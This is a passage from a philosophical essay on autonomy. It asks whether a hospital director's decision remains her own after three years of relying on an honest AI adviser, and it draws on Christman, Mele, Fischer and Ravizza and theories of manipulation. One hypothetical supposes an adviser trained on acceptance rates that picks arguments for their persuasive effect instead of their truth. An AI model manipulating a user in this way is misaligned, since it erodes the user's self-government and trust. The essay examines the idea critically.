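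John Christman opposes these accounts. He argues that requiring people to respond to objectively good reasons turns autonomy into clear thinking, disqualifies everyone some of the time, and abandons the idea of government by the self. O'Shea, in *Autonomy and Orthonomy*, answers each charge. Responding to reasons involves feelings as well as intellect, since concern or unease can alert someone to a reason. The standard isn't too strict if autonomy is an ideal of character that people approach by degrees, rather than a test for legal protection. On the third charge, O'Shea points out that Christman's own account has the same problem, because it rules out manifestly inconsistent beliefs and desires, and a person might reject consistency as a standard.

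That last reply shows that Christman is not alone, but it doesn't remove the worry. O'Shea takes an example from Richard Arneson of a parent who "helps" his son to walk in a way that guarantees the boy isn't walking on his own. Good reasons could similarly guide Mara's hospitals without any contribution from her.

It therefore matters whether a theory requires responsiveness to reasons or, like those of Christman and Mele, only to one's own reasoning. The second requirement is that a person be able to assess her motives in light of her beliefs, true or false, and her other desires, and to change those motives accordingly. Someone can meet the first requirement without the second. Suppose Mara obeyed recommendations that she couldn't connect with anything else she believed. Thanks to the adviser, her orders would respond to the reasons there are, but not to any reasoning of her own.

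### Othello

Buss and Westlund object that people can govern themselves without being able to see what they have reason to do. Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. He fails to do what he has good reason to do, but the killing is his own act. Buss and Westlund think he would still have been accountable if jealousy or vanity had made him unable to respond to the evidence. To excuse him, they say, one would have to become an incompatibilist and excuse everyone whose character, formed by forces outside their control, determines their choices.

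The inference to incompatibilism is too quick. A reasons-responsiveness theorist would excuse a blinded Othello because he couldn't take in the evidence, whatever caused the blindness. That doesn't commit her to excusing a calmer husband whose character determined him just as surely to check the story first.

Shakespeare's Othello is also too responsive to reasons for the objection to work. He demands proof before he believes Iago, and when Iago's wife explains about the handkerchief, he understands what he has done. That is enough to meet Fischer and Ravizza's low threshold. He went wrong mostly because his evidence came from a trusted adviser who was lying.

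Buss and Westlund imagine an Othello who could not have responded to any evidence, and his case is harder. Many of us would still hold him accountable. But this judgment seems to depend on the jealousy being part of who he is, since we would hesitate if a brain tumour had caused the same rage and blindness. If that is right, responsiveness can't be all that people mean when they call an act someone's own. O'Shea's answer to the charge of strictness is probably the best one here too. On that answer, Othello has enough control to be accountable for the killing, though he falls far short of the ideal. But then a critic who finds Mara unresponsive can say only that she governed the closure poorly, not that the order had nothing to do with her.

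### Which process produced the order?

To make even that more modest criticism, we have to say which process we are testing. We could include both the adviser's work in gathering the facts, weighing them and making a recommendation, and Mara's in reading it, agreeing and signing. Or we could include only Mara's own weighing, and treat the recommendation as one of the things she weighed, like a letter from the mayor. Fischer and Ravizza's definition refers to "the same kind of mechanism" but gives no rule for sorting mechanisms into kinds, and the verdict on Mara depends on how we sort them.

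Suppose, for example, that there are ten altered situations, each with a decisive reason to keep the ward open. In one, snow shuts the road for eight weeks every winter, and in another, for twelve. In others, the next hospital is about to lose its own maternity unit, a new factory will double the number of births, or the valley's only ambulance crew has resigned. The adviser identifies the reason in nine of the ten and recommends keeping the ward open. It misses the reason in the tenth, which is a solemn promise that Mara's predecessor made to the valley and nobody wrote down.

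Mara follows the adviser in all ten cases, but without its help she would spot the reason in two. She would catch the missing ambulance crew and the eight-week snow closure, but not the twelve-week one, because that figure is in an appendix and she reads such files in forty minutes on a Thursday evening.

| | Reasons spotted | Ward stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Mara and the adviser together | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
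| Mara's own weighing | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10, if she acted on it |

The joint process easily passes the reasons-responsiveness test. Its one failure makes sense, since a process that works from documents will overlook what no document contains. Mara's own weighing fails the test because it misses most of the reasons, and it resembles the judgment of the concert-goer who sees that $5 million is too much but not that $6 million is.

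The test holds fixed the process that actually operated, so it doesn't help Mara that she could do better with a different one. With six weeks and a couple of analysts, she might spot eight of the ten reasons, which is how she could run the network if the adviser vanished, but she didn't take six weeks over this decision.

Now leave the facts in all ten situations as they are and reverse the advice. Where the adviser recommended keeping the ward open, it now recommends closing it, with arguments that read just as well, and in the tenth situation it does the opposite. If Mara still follows it every time, the ward stays open in one situation instead of nine, although nothing in the valley has changed. Nothing in her own contribution picked up the difference. (Experimenters have tested how far real people behave like this by giving them wrong AI answers.)

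Reversing the advice doesn't prove that the joint process wasn't Mara's. It shows that nearly all the sensitivity to reasons is in the adviser, but leaves open whether Mara can claim that sensitivity as part of her own way of deciding. A defender of the joint description can reply that the reversal replaces the mechanism instead of testing it, as tampering with Mara's brain would. The reply has some force. If a technician secretly swapped left and right on every scan, a good surgeon would open the wrong knee, and nobody would conclude that surgeons have no control over what they do.

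### What would justify including the adviser?

The obvious argument for including the adviser is that it did most of the work leading to the decision, so a description that leaves it out is inaccurate. Knutzen's reason for writing of normative "capacity" instead of "competence" also gives some support to a broad description. Competence suggests something wholly inside a person, whereas he finds it plausible that the abilities relevant to autonomy depend partly on the person's situation. A director with a good library can respond to more reasons than one without, and perhaps an AI adviser helps her in the same way.

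If a decision were yours whenever you and your adviser together responded well to reasons, far too many decisions would count as yours. Fischer and Ravizza compare a person under direct manipulation to a marionette, and a marionette and a wise puppeteer together respond very well to reasons. *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (Knutzen, 2020) discusses a more realistic case, Thomas Hill's deferential wife. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, and tends not to form interests or ideals of her own. If her husband had excellent judgment, the couple would pass any test of receptivity to reasons, but his judgment wouldn't make her life more self-governed. Some philosophers do think that she is autonomous, but only because she chose her subservience, which would be just as true if her husband had poor judgment.

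Receptivity requires the agent herself to recognise the reason. Unlike the marionette, Mara meets this requirement, because she understands why the snow matters when the adviser tells her about it. Similarly, a passenger who shouts that there is a reef ahead doesn't take over the steering. On this reading, the adviser extends what Mara can recognise, and the order still responds to reasons through her understanding of them.

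But the reversed advice would convince her too. If she finds good and bad arguments equally persuasive, being convinced does not help her recognise the good ones. The important number may therefore be how many of the bad recommendations Mara would reject after reading them, which the example does not give. Someone who would spot only two of the reasons by herself might still reject eight of the ten reversed recommendations, just as many people can check a proof that they could never have found. Mara would have a strong claim to the joint process if she could do this, but only a weak one if she follows the adviser whatever it recommends.

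Sometimes Mara won't be able to judge a recommendation even after reading it, just as a patient usually can't judge the choice of implant. Her reliance on the adviser may still respond to reasons. We can test this by supposing that she keeps consulting the adviser in the same way but its record gets worse. If she would look for a second opinion once complications rose across the network and staff began to leave, she passes, like a patient who would leave a surgeon whose operations kept failing. She might make several bad decisions before she noticed the problem. If nothing could shake her contentment, she would fail this test as well.

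It therefore seems reasonable to include the adviser in Mara's mechanism to the extent that she can tell its good advice from its bad, or would find out if it became unreliable. Fischer and Ravizza don't state this rule. It also gives no simple verdict on the ward, because we know from the base case that Mara found the reasons convincing, but not whether worse ones would also have convinced her.

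### Does ownership decide it?

Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism belong to the person, which might seem to make such a rule unnecessary. If Mara regards consulting the adviser as her way of deciding things, and accepts that she is a fair target for the anger of people in the valley, she has taken responsibility for the joint process. If she tells herself that the system decides and she only signs, she hasn't taken responsibility for it and is like the addict who gives in because he knows resistance is futile. Fischer and Ravizza say such a person lacks "self-engagement".

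This is a good reason to think less of a director who uses the machine to avoid responsibility. But we can't use it to choose between the two descriptions for a director who has taken responsibility under both, as Mara probably has. She grew up accepting blame for decisions she reached by thinking, and for three years she has done the same when she consulted the machine.

Accepting blame is also poor evidence of control. A minister may resign over a clerk's mistake, and sincerely feel that she should, without having had any influence on what the clerk wrote. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer uses the ownership condition for a different purpose, which is to explain why someone under direct and immediate manipulation isn't responsible, while someone can be responsible if another being designed their life only at the outset. An adviser that talks honestly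 to a grown woman for three years neither manipulates her in this way nor designs her life at the outset.

### A blind spot in the joint process

Even if we settle on the joint description, neither the adviser nor Mara would have spotted the unwritten promise. Nine successes out of ten make the process responsive overall, but if the predecessor did make the promise, they don't make this decision responsive to it.

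Todd and Tognazzini press this point with the case of Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can see that anybody else's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he can't see this about yours. His mechanism is receptive to many reasons in a fairly regular pattern, so Fischer and Ravizza have to hold him responsible for slapping you, even though he could not have recognised the reason against it. If they reply that the pattern is too odd to count, they also have to excuse him when he slaps Jessica, even though he understands that her pain matters.

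People plainly have blind spots, so the account can't be repaired by assuming that whoever can recognise one reason can recognise every reason. Todd and Tognazzini are more sympathetic to the idea that whoever can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise all reasons of that type. But this doesn't solve the problem, because Tony might be blind to pain in general and sensitive to everything else. They conclude that the person must at least be able to recognise the reason actually present.

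This condition is hard to meet for anyone who relies on one source for nearly everything. Separate advisers would have different gaps in what they know, and an old union official might have remembered the promise. An adviser that works only from documents leaves Mara with the same gap in every decision where something unwritten matters, and its good record elsewhere makes her less likely to look for that gap.

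### Meaningful human control

People who design and regulate AI systems have had to decide in practice what counts as the mechanism. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics pointed out that putting a person in the loop achieves little if the machine works faster than she can follow. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) describes how Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted Fischer and Ravizza's conditions in 2018 to give the phrase a definite meaning. Others have since applied their framework to surgical robots, diagnostic algorithms and self-driving cars.

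Responsiveness is here called "tracking", which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The system includes the machine and the people and institutions around it. A self-driving car should get its passenger home in time for the football, but it should also take corners at a safe speed and obey a stop sign that he would ignore.

Ownership becomes "tracing", which requires at least one human being to understand what the system can do and appreciate her own moral responsibility for its behaviour. Naming somebody isn't enough. For example, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Calling the safety driver responsible would not satisfy the condition unless the driver had the training and the practical means to act on that responsibility.

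Tracking uses the joint description, which suits its purpose. The women of the valley need somebody or something to notice the snow, and it makes little difference to them whether Mara or the adviser does. But for the same reason, tracking can't show that the order was Mara's, just as a hospital network could respond to every relevant human reason while its director did nothing but sign.

Tracing comes closer, because it concerns a particular person. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, a personnel executive who rejects an applicant on the recommendation of a hiring system. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to believe it isn't, and he can't see how it reaches its recommendations. Kozlovski reports that Baum and colleagues conclude Herbert isn't accountable for the discrimination, because he had too little access to what he was really doing. Mara is better off than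 Herbert because her adviser gives its reasons, but how much better off again depends on whether she could tell if they were bad.

Kozlovski's main argument is a problem for any test that relies on decisive reasons. Weighing the reasons doesn't always favour one option. In all ten of the altered situations there was a decisive reason to keep the ward open, but in the situation Mara actually faced there may have been no decisive reason either way. She had to rank the valley's access against lives elsewhere, and a sensible person might have put either first. If so, a process could have registered every reason correctly and still not settled what to do. Mara settled it by giving priority to the lives saved elsewhere, and three years earlier she might have given priority to the valley.

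## Historical accounts: the decision is yours if you came by your values in the right way

If Mara would have put the valley first three years ago, she has since come to rank lives and access differently. Historical theorists think that whether the closure was her decision depends on how that change happened, however firmly she endorses the ranking today.

The simplest historical condition supplements endorsement. Gerald Dworkin came to define autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. But anyone who can tamper with a person's desires can also tamper with her opinion of them, as the surgeon did when installing Mara's contentment overnight. Dworkin therefore also requires "procedural independence". Knutzen explains that this means a person's choices must come from her capacity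 for reflection, without coercion, manipulation or other conditions that undermine autonomy.

Procedural independence concerns how a person judges her own motives, and she can have it however much she listens to others. A novice who decides with a clear head to obey her abbess can have it. So can Mara, since her adviser neither coerces nor manipulates her. But we can't apply the phrase "other conditions that undermine autonomy" to a new kind of influence, such as three years of honest argument from a machine, without already knowing whether that influence undermines autonomy. John Christman thought Dworkin's theory was still incomplete and proposed a test based on the person's own reaction to how her desires developed.

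### Would she have resisted?

Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, starts from the fact that nobody is self-made. Outside influences explain everyone's values, so a theory of autonomy has to separate the influences that leave a value one's own from those that don't. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions that Christman arrived at. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

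1. she did not resist its development when attending to that process, or would not have resisted it had she attended to the process;
2. her lack of resistance did not arise, or would not have arisen, under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection; and
3. the self-reflection involved is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

The words "would not have resisted" matter most in practice, since people rarely watch their desires form. Minimal rationality requires only that the person's beliefs not openly contradict one another and that her preferences not be circular. Her beliefs needn't be true, since Christman rejects any requirement of objectively good reasons.

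He also explains why he doesn't think a coherent set of desires is enough. Brainwashers might condition someone so thoroughly that she kept developing in the direction they had chosen for the rest of her life. Her desires would be coherent even though the brainwashers had produced all of them.

Mele objected that a person can acquire a desire in the right way and later be unable to get rid of it, even when she thinks she should. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, retells his example of Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to make herself addicted to heroin to experience its effects directly. Later she judges that the experiment is too dangerous, but she can't get rid of the craving. Alice didn't resist the craving's development, since she was trying to cause it, so by the 1991 conditions it remains autonomous for as long as she has it. Mele suggested a further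 condition: the person must either be able to shed the desire or not rationally judge it best to do so. The second alternative allows for people like Martin Luther, who reportedly said that he could do no other but didn't think he should abandon his convictions.

Weimer finds this too weak. He imagines another addict who has the willpower to quit, but the drug prevents her from ever considering whether she should. In his view, a person keeps control of a value only if she would notice evidence that she should reconsider it, and could then reconsider it rationally. Suppose that the night before his hearing, Luther had seen reliable evidence that a translator had forged the passages he relied on. If he couldn't have taken it in, we would start to doubt that he governed his convictions.

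Weimer also considers a version in which Alice will reconsider her addiction only if her husband asks her to. This is a sensible precaution as long as he is a good judge, but she has to be able to notice if he becomes an addict himself. Mara made a similar arrangement when she asked the adviser whether she was relying on it too much. By Weimer's standard, something other than the adviser must also be able to prompt her to reconsider her reliance.

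In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) admits faults in his 1991 test. Irrelevant accidents could affect what a person would have done in a hypothetical situation. A person's view of a trait may also differ from their view of how they acquired it. Someone might love being able to play the piano but hate the methods of the teacher who taught them. If they would have resisted those lessons, the test seems to imply that their love of playing isn't their own, which is hard to believe.

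His 2009 book, *The Politics of Persons*, sets new conditions for autonomy, which Quante (2012) quotes in *Autonomous by default*. They apply to a person's basic values and commitments. Two of them concern competence: she can form effective intentions to act on the value, and she has a general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives. The rest concern authenticity. If she reflected on the value at length, under a variety of conditions and in light of an adequate description of how she came to have it, she would not be alienated from it. Being alienated would mean feeling and judging that the value cannot be part of an acceptable story of her life. Her reflection must also be free of distortion. The pianist now meets the conditions, because he can deplore the lessons and still be glad that he plays.

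Quante complains that Christman wavers over how much alienation disqualifies a value. Christman sometimes describes alienation as a strong reaction, in which a person feels constrained by a trait and decidedly wants to repudiate it. If only this reaction counts, hardly any value fails the test. If milder reservations also count, the test becomes nearly as demanding as wholehearted endorsement, a standard Christman was trying to avoid. Quante would prefer to treat people as autonomous by default and consider specific challenges as they come up.

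### Ann and Beth

Cyr retells Mele's best-known example, about two philosophers, in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Her equally talented colleague Beth values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years of careful reflection. She enjoys her life and is confident that long days in the office would spoil it. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and then brainwashers to give Beth Ann's hierarchy of values and erase any values that compete with it. Beth now stays at the office into the evening to review a manuscript for a journal.

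If anyone asked Beth why she stayed, she would give Ann's reasons with Ann's enthusiasm. She fully endorses what she is doing, and she would go home for the same reasons as Ann would. So if Ann governs herself when she stays late and Beth doesn't, the difference can't be in their present minds. It has to be in their pasts. (Fischer and Ravizza can distinguish the two women only because their ownership condition also concerns the past.)

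Some philosophers deny that there is a difference. Cyr quotes Manuel Vargas, who thinks that if brainwashers made Beth evil for a single day, she would be responsible for the evil she did that day. Others have looked for a hidden difference in the present, such as an inability to reflect critically on implanted values. But Weimer points out that the brainwashers can leave this ability intact and make the new values so central that Beth judges everything else about herself by them.

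Vargas is talking about moral responsibility, but the example is more convincing as a case about autonomy. We could blame Beth for writing a careless review and still think that the dean had taken away her control over her life. She had spent years working out what she cared about, and he replaced those values with ones that suited the department.

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), which Weimer quotes at length, Mele explains what has gone wrong in such cases. He calls a value compelled if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities to control her mental life, and the bypassing left her practically unable to shed it. These capacities include assessing and revising her values rationally and identifying with values after informed, critical reflection. She is practically unable to shed a value if the conditions that would let her drop it won't arise without her and she can't bring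 them about.

A value is compelled only if it meets both parts of the definition. A devoted father may be unable to stop caring about his children, but if his devotion grew out of his own experience and reflection, it isn't compelled. An implanted whim that Beth could drop tomorrow isn't compelled either. Mele also makes two exceptions. Bypassing doesn't count if the person arranged it herself, for example by paying a hypnotist to make her dislike cigarettes. And a value isn't compelled if she has, or used to have, other values that would support her identifying with it, unless those values are themselves unshakeable products of bypassing she didn't ask for.

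Beth is a harder case for Christman's later view. If she learned exactly what the dean did, she would assess the news by the values that the brainwashers gave her, and might well conclude that he did her a favour. Weimer therefore doubts that Christman can handle such cases, because Beth's reaction is determined by her present mind, which is just like Ann's. Christman could reply that the brainwashing has distorted Beth's reflection, and that his last condition rules out such distortion. But he would then need a way to recognise distortion other than by her reaction.

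Mele allows that implanted values can become a person's own in time. In a longer version of the story, Beth reflects on her new life a year later and embraces it, because it supports what she had always valued most, which the brainwashers had not changed. Cyr asks why she couldn't have done this as soon as the brainwashers had finished. Part of the answer may be that after a year of living this way she knows what she has lost and gained from the long days, which she didn't know on the first evening.

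### Mara's three years

When the adviser argued that a ward with few births can't keep its staff in practice, Mara followed the argument, compared it with what she knew about hospitals and agreed. Her priorities changed through the capacities that Beth's brainwashers bypassed. On Mele's definition, her new ranking isn't compelled even if she can no longer give it up, because a value is compelled only if those capacities were also bypassed.

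Mele could object only to attitudes that Mara picked up alongside the arguments. If the adviser always gives the survival figures first, she may have started looking for them first, though nobody gave her a reason to. This habit bypassed her judgment, but she could drop it once someone pointed it out, so it isn't compelled either. This doesn't quite prove that her values are her own because, as Weimer notes, Mele has described one way in which a value can fail to be a person's own, and there may be others.

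To apply Christman's test, we have to imagine a conversation that Mara has never had. Her deputy goes through three years of files and shows her how her decisions have changed. In the first autumn she rejected the adviser's recommendation to close a small clinic because its patients would have had too far to travel. A year later she closed a similar clinic after hesitating for a week. This spring she closed the maternity ward after reading for one evening.

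She might reply that she used to be sentimental about small clinics and has learned better. Or she might be dismayed that she has become the kind of administrator she used to argue with. Under the 2009 conditions, the first reaction would make the ranking hers, provided nothing had distorted her reflection. Her dismay would count against it only if she felt she couldn't keep that ranking and still accept the story of her life, so passing dismay wouldn't be enough.

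The 1991 conditions might give a different result, because they are most naturally read as being about how Mara would have reacted while the change was happening. That first autumn, she might have resisted a change that she is now glad of. It isn't obvious which reaction should count, because she hadn't heard most of the arguments then, and those arguments helped form the priorities she now uses to judge them.

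The later test also depends on an adequate description of her history, and the adviser has the fullest record of it. Even an honest adviser would have to leave nearly everything out of a summary of three years, and Mara might react differently to a summary of the lives saved than to a list of the places that lost a service. She would be wise to see her deputy's version as well.

### Change by small steps

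Suppose we could put a number on Mara's priorities. When she first consulted the adviser, she would have made the women of the valley drive at most twelve minutes further to save one more life a year elsewhere. Every three months, a good argument about a particular case raised this limit by four minutes. After twelve such arguments the limit is sixty minutes, which is enough to close the ward. The example is a problem for both Christman and Mele, whatever experiments find about how far AI advice shifts people's values.

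Christman's first condition concerns "the development" of a desire, which we can describe as a series of steps or as a single change. Mara attended to all twelve steps and resisted none. She never attended to the whole change from twelve minutes to sixty, so we have to ask whether she would have resisted it if she had. Three years ago, the sixty-minute limit on its own would probably have horrified her. But Christman is asking about the process, which includes the arguments, and Mara might have accepted the change if she had seen all twelve arguments along with the result.

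By looking at the whole change, Mara could also see that all twelve arguments moved her in the same direction, which she couldn't learn from any one step. If each had been equally likely to move her either way, the chance of twelve moves towards longer drives would be one in 4,096. So either the case for saving lives elsewhere was stronger than she used to think, or there was some bias in which cases and arguments came up. Even an honest adviser could have such a bias without knowing it. Mara could have checked each argument well and never had a reason to wonder about this.

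Mele has less to say about slow change. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) restates a sufficient condition for someone not being responsible for an action. The person's long-standing values, for which she was responsible, ruled out even a desire to act in that way. Then very recent manipulation, without her consent, suddenly and radically transformed those values. As a result, either she is as unable to act otherwise as Luther was, or any ability to do so comes only from other values the manipulators gave her. Mara's change was neither sudden nor the result of manipulation, so this condition doesn't apply to her. But Mele doesn't claim that every slow change is harmless.

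Cyr raises a related difficulty with another of Mele's examples. Carl has resolved not to eat snacks for six months, but he gives in about one day in ten. A manipulator flashes a subliminal message that gives him one more urge of the usual strength, and he eats a snack. Mele finds it plausible that Carl is responsible for eating it, as long as he is responsible when he gives in to his ordinary urges. We can imagine a series of cases in which the message gets slightly stronger each time, until Carl is as helpless as Beth. Unless responsibility comes in degrees, it must disappear all at once at some point in the series. Cyr prefers to say that it declines gradually as the person loses control.

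Autonomy probably comes in degrees too, but Mara's series is different from Carl's. The adviser's influence was no more forceful in the twelfth argument than in the first, and she could have disagreed each time. A young doctor might change as much over ten years of night shifts, from wanting to save everyone to deciding who gets the last bed, without anyone thinking she had lost control of her values. So the problem can't be that the steps were small. A more plausible criticism is that Mara had a good deal of control over each step but less over the overall change, because she never looked at it. If so, she would gain some control by going through the files with her deputy, even if she then decided to keep the sixty-minute limit.

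### Upbringing and agents without a past

Noggle's *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* (1995) begins with two people who are moved to bark like dogs at someone wearing a necktie. A psychologist kidnapped Jack and conditioned him to feel this urge. Jill lives in a culture where mourners wear ties and others greet them by barking, and she wants to show respect. Most of us would say that Jill's motive is her own and Jack's isn't. Jill can explain what her barking is for, and it fits with her concern for the bereaved. But if she grew up in that culture, it probably taught her this concern as well, before she was old enough to assess it.

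Every historical theorist has to deal with the fact that a small child can hardly reflect on her first values in even a minimally rational way and has few capacities for anyone to bypass. If those first values aren't her own, it is hard to see how anything she later builds on them could be.

Cyr uses this to argue against historical conditions on moral responsibility. At some point, children become responsible for what they do, even though the characters they act from are entirely a matter of luck. He sees no relevant difference between these children and Beth, so he concludes that she is responsible for staying late, although less so than Ann, because she had less control over the values she acted on.

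Mele replies that even small children have some control over their values, since they notice the consequences of what they do and adjust. He imagines Mickey, a kind little boy who is about to become responsible for his actions. If manipulators gave Mickey a little rascal's values overnight and he was nasty to a playmate in the morning, it would seem unfair to blame him. Cyr thinks such control makes no difference if it falls short of what responsibility requires.

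It may be more useful to ask how an upbringing affects the child's later ability to question it. Buss and Westlund, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describe indoctrination that leaves a person unable to question her own attitudes, so that her "programmers" govern her instead. Ordinary parents also give their children values without asking them, but most of them help their children become able to reject those values. By this standard, Mara's three years compare well with most childhoods, as long as she can still argue with the adviser as well as she could at the start.

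Mele goes further and asks whether a person needs a past at all. He imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic with beliefs, desires and values, and with the ability to shed any of them. He isn't sure such a being is possible, but he thinks that if she is, her values may be her own from the first moment. He also imagines "minutelings", cloned bodies that technicians keep unconscious for years and then give a copy of someone's psychology, including false memories. A minuteling then lives for no more than a minute, and Mele takes no position on whether it is responsible for a decision it makes in that time.

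Because of examples like these, he requires only that a person not have the wrong kind of history, without also requiring the right kind. Christman's 1991 test is hard to apply to Athena, because there was no process for her to resist. His later test is easier to apply, because she could learn that she came from nowhere and still not feel estranged from her values.

Mele's version also shifts the burden of proof from Mara to her critics. They would have to find something in the three years that spoiled her ranking, and she wouldn't need to prove that she acquired it well.

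### The charge of circularity

To find it, the critic would have to know what spoils a history. Dworkin rules out influences that undermine autonomy, Christman rules out factors that inhibit or distort reflection, and Mele rules out bypassing. The objection is that nobody can tell which histories these phrases exclude without already knowing what autonomy is. Buss and Westlund argue that if philosophers simply stipulate that certain influences "pervert" a person's reasoning, they don't explain why those influences threaten self-government and others don't. Christman comes close to admitting the problem in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, where he writes that independence may have no fixed meaning until we know what kinds of independence self-rule requires.

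This problem is easy to miss in cases of brainwashing, because nearly everyone agrees about those cases. Religious conversion is less clear. Cyr discusses a despicable man who "sees the light", finds that he has new values and does something good because of them. The man didn't reason his way to these values. If his conversion bypassed his capacities, many of the changes that people are most grateful for may not be their own. If it didn't, we need to know how it differs from what happened to Beth. It would be circular to answer that the convert still governs himself.

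Mele can reply by first describing the relevant capacities as abilities to assess and revise one's values, without mentioning autonomy. Whether an influence bypassed them is then a question about causes. This avoids the circularity, but he still has to decide how much the capacities must contribute. Mara, for example, assessed every argument the adviser gave her, but not how it chose them.

Christman replies that no process subverts everyone's autonomy, because for any process a critic names, he can imagine a person who would want to form her choices that way. If this wish is autonomous, we shouldn't call her non-autonomous merely because she uses unconventional means. A smoker who pays a hypnotist is an everyday example. But the reply depends on her wish being autonomous, and we still need a way to tell whether it is.

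Reasons-responsiveness theorists can complete the account by saying that the harmful influences are those that make a person's reasoning less sensitive to the reasons there are. This is informative, but it makes history hardly matter, since we could test for insensitivity in the present without asking how it arose. We would also have to judge Ann and Beth alike again, because they are sensitive to the same reasons.

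A historical theorist might instead accept a little circularity and argue from clear cases to unclear ones. We can see that the dean took something from Beth without defining autonomy, and then ask how closely other cases resemble hers. This approach is reasonable, but it helps least when a case is unlike all the clear ones, as Mara's is.

Buss and Westlund also describe a proposal from philosophers who emphasise how much self-government depends on our relations with other people. On this view, other people can undermine someone's autonomy by preventing her from developing the self-respect or self-trust she needs to form her own point of view. This could apply to Mara even though her adviser is honest. She used to overrule it when they disagreed. If she now assumes in every disagreement that she must have missed something, she has lost some of that self-trust, perhaps only because the adviser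 was right more often than she was.

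## What remains of the worry when there is no manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics that someone called Irving might use to get Tonya to change her plans. One is to make her doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on his advice. Mara may have ended up in much the same position as Tonya, although her adviser did nothing but give her good advice for three years. If Irving threatens Tonya's autonomy because he manipulates her, it is unclear what anyone could still object to in Mara's case.

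### Four definitions of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and an adviser might be innocent of it on one definition and guilty on another.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects a person in ways she isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Even if an adviser gives all its reasons, part of its influence is hidden if it puts the survival figures first because directors then tend to agree. To avoid this, it would have to tell Mara what the order does, or vary it. Susser and colleagues also write of targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how people decide, which implies an aim, so an order the adviser used by accident probably wouldn't count as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are manipulative too, though they are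 hard to miss. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator hides his intentions rather than his influence, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither.

Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers only extreme methods, such as subliminal advertising as people imagine it, and none of Irving's ten tactics would count. But if bypassing reason includes any influence other than rational argument, then wearing a suit to an interview is manipulation. Massimo Renzo proposes a view in between, on which a manipulator intentionally uses another person's reasoning to make her respond badly to the reasons she has.

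An adviser can appeal to Mara's emotions without bypassing her reason. Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, discusses a woman who returns embezzled money after her father tells her he didn't raise her to be a thief. Pugh thinks shame moved her by helping her see her reasons not to steal. He contrasts this with a shade of pink that reportedly made prison inmates less violent without giving them anything to think about. Mara's adviser could therefore describe a woman in labour on an icy road to help Mara understand what an hour's drive means, but not simply because frightened directors decide faster. Unlike Renzo, Pugh doesn't require intention, since he is interested in how an influence affects a person.

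Robert Noggle defines manipulation as a kind of trickery. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that the manipulator thinks apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if the person dwells on something that matters less. This requires intention, so an adviser that passes on a wrong birth figure in good faith tricks nobody. But it would trick Mara if it used true statements to make her more worried about the budget than it thought she should be.

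In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk objects that some manipulators don't want anyone to fall short of anything. He imagines a politician who doesn't care about the environment but wins votes by giving voters good arguments for protecting it. The voters are right to accept the arguments. Klenk still calls this manipulation, because the politician chose the arguments for their effect and didn't care whether they revealed reasons to the voters.

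Klenk's definition makes it hardest for an honest adviser to avoid manipulation. If its developers had trained it on how often directors accepted its recommendations, it might give Mara sound arguments only because they tend to persuade her. To avoid manipulating her in Klenk's sense, it would have to choose arguments because they help her see her reasons, and drop any that persuaded her without doing so. It wouldn't have to share her goals, since Klenk allows that someone can put up a poster listing a medicine's real benefits without caring about passers-by, and still not manipulate them. He also thinks that people who sulk or charm their way to what they want can manipulate others without intending to. His definition is therefore easier to apply to machines, because we can test how an adviser would choose its arguments in different circumstances without first settling whether it has intentions.

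The base case therefore needs to be slightly stricter, so that Mara's adviser tells her how its presentation might sway her, appeals to her feelings only when they help her see a reason, and would give up any argument that worked for the wrong reasons. The adviser then does not manipulate her under any of these definitions.

### Buss and Pugh on manipulation and autonomy

The absence of manipulation matters less if manipulation doesn't undermine autonomy anyway. Sarah Buss argued in *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons* (2005) that people can govern themselves even when they are manipulated or deceived. According to Martin and Strudler, she considers it a metaphysical error to think that deception essentially conflicts with autonomy, and denies that such a conflict explains why deception is sometimes wrong. A deceived person still considers what to do and acts on what she takes to be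 good reasons. Everyone decides with incomplete information and under influences they didn't choose, so on this view a lie is one more limit on what a person knows when she governs herself. Martin and Strudler agree with Buss that seduction and deception are sometimes morally fine, but still think that autonomy helps to explain why deception is wrong when it is.

Manipulation might even help someone govern herself. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Klenk also denies that manipulation necessarily reduces autonomy, though he thinks it often does.

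Buss is right that a deceived person can make a real decision. But people who govern themselves badly also make real decisions, so this doesn't show how far the deceived person governs herself. Buss's argument also makes it harder to dismiss worries about honest advice. If calling an influence manipulative doesn't settle whether it undermines autonomy, we have to look at what the influence does to the person, and honest advice might have the same effect as manipulation.

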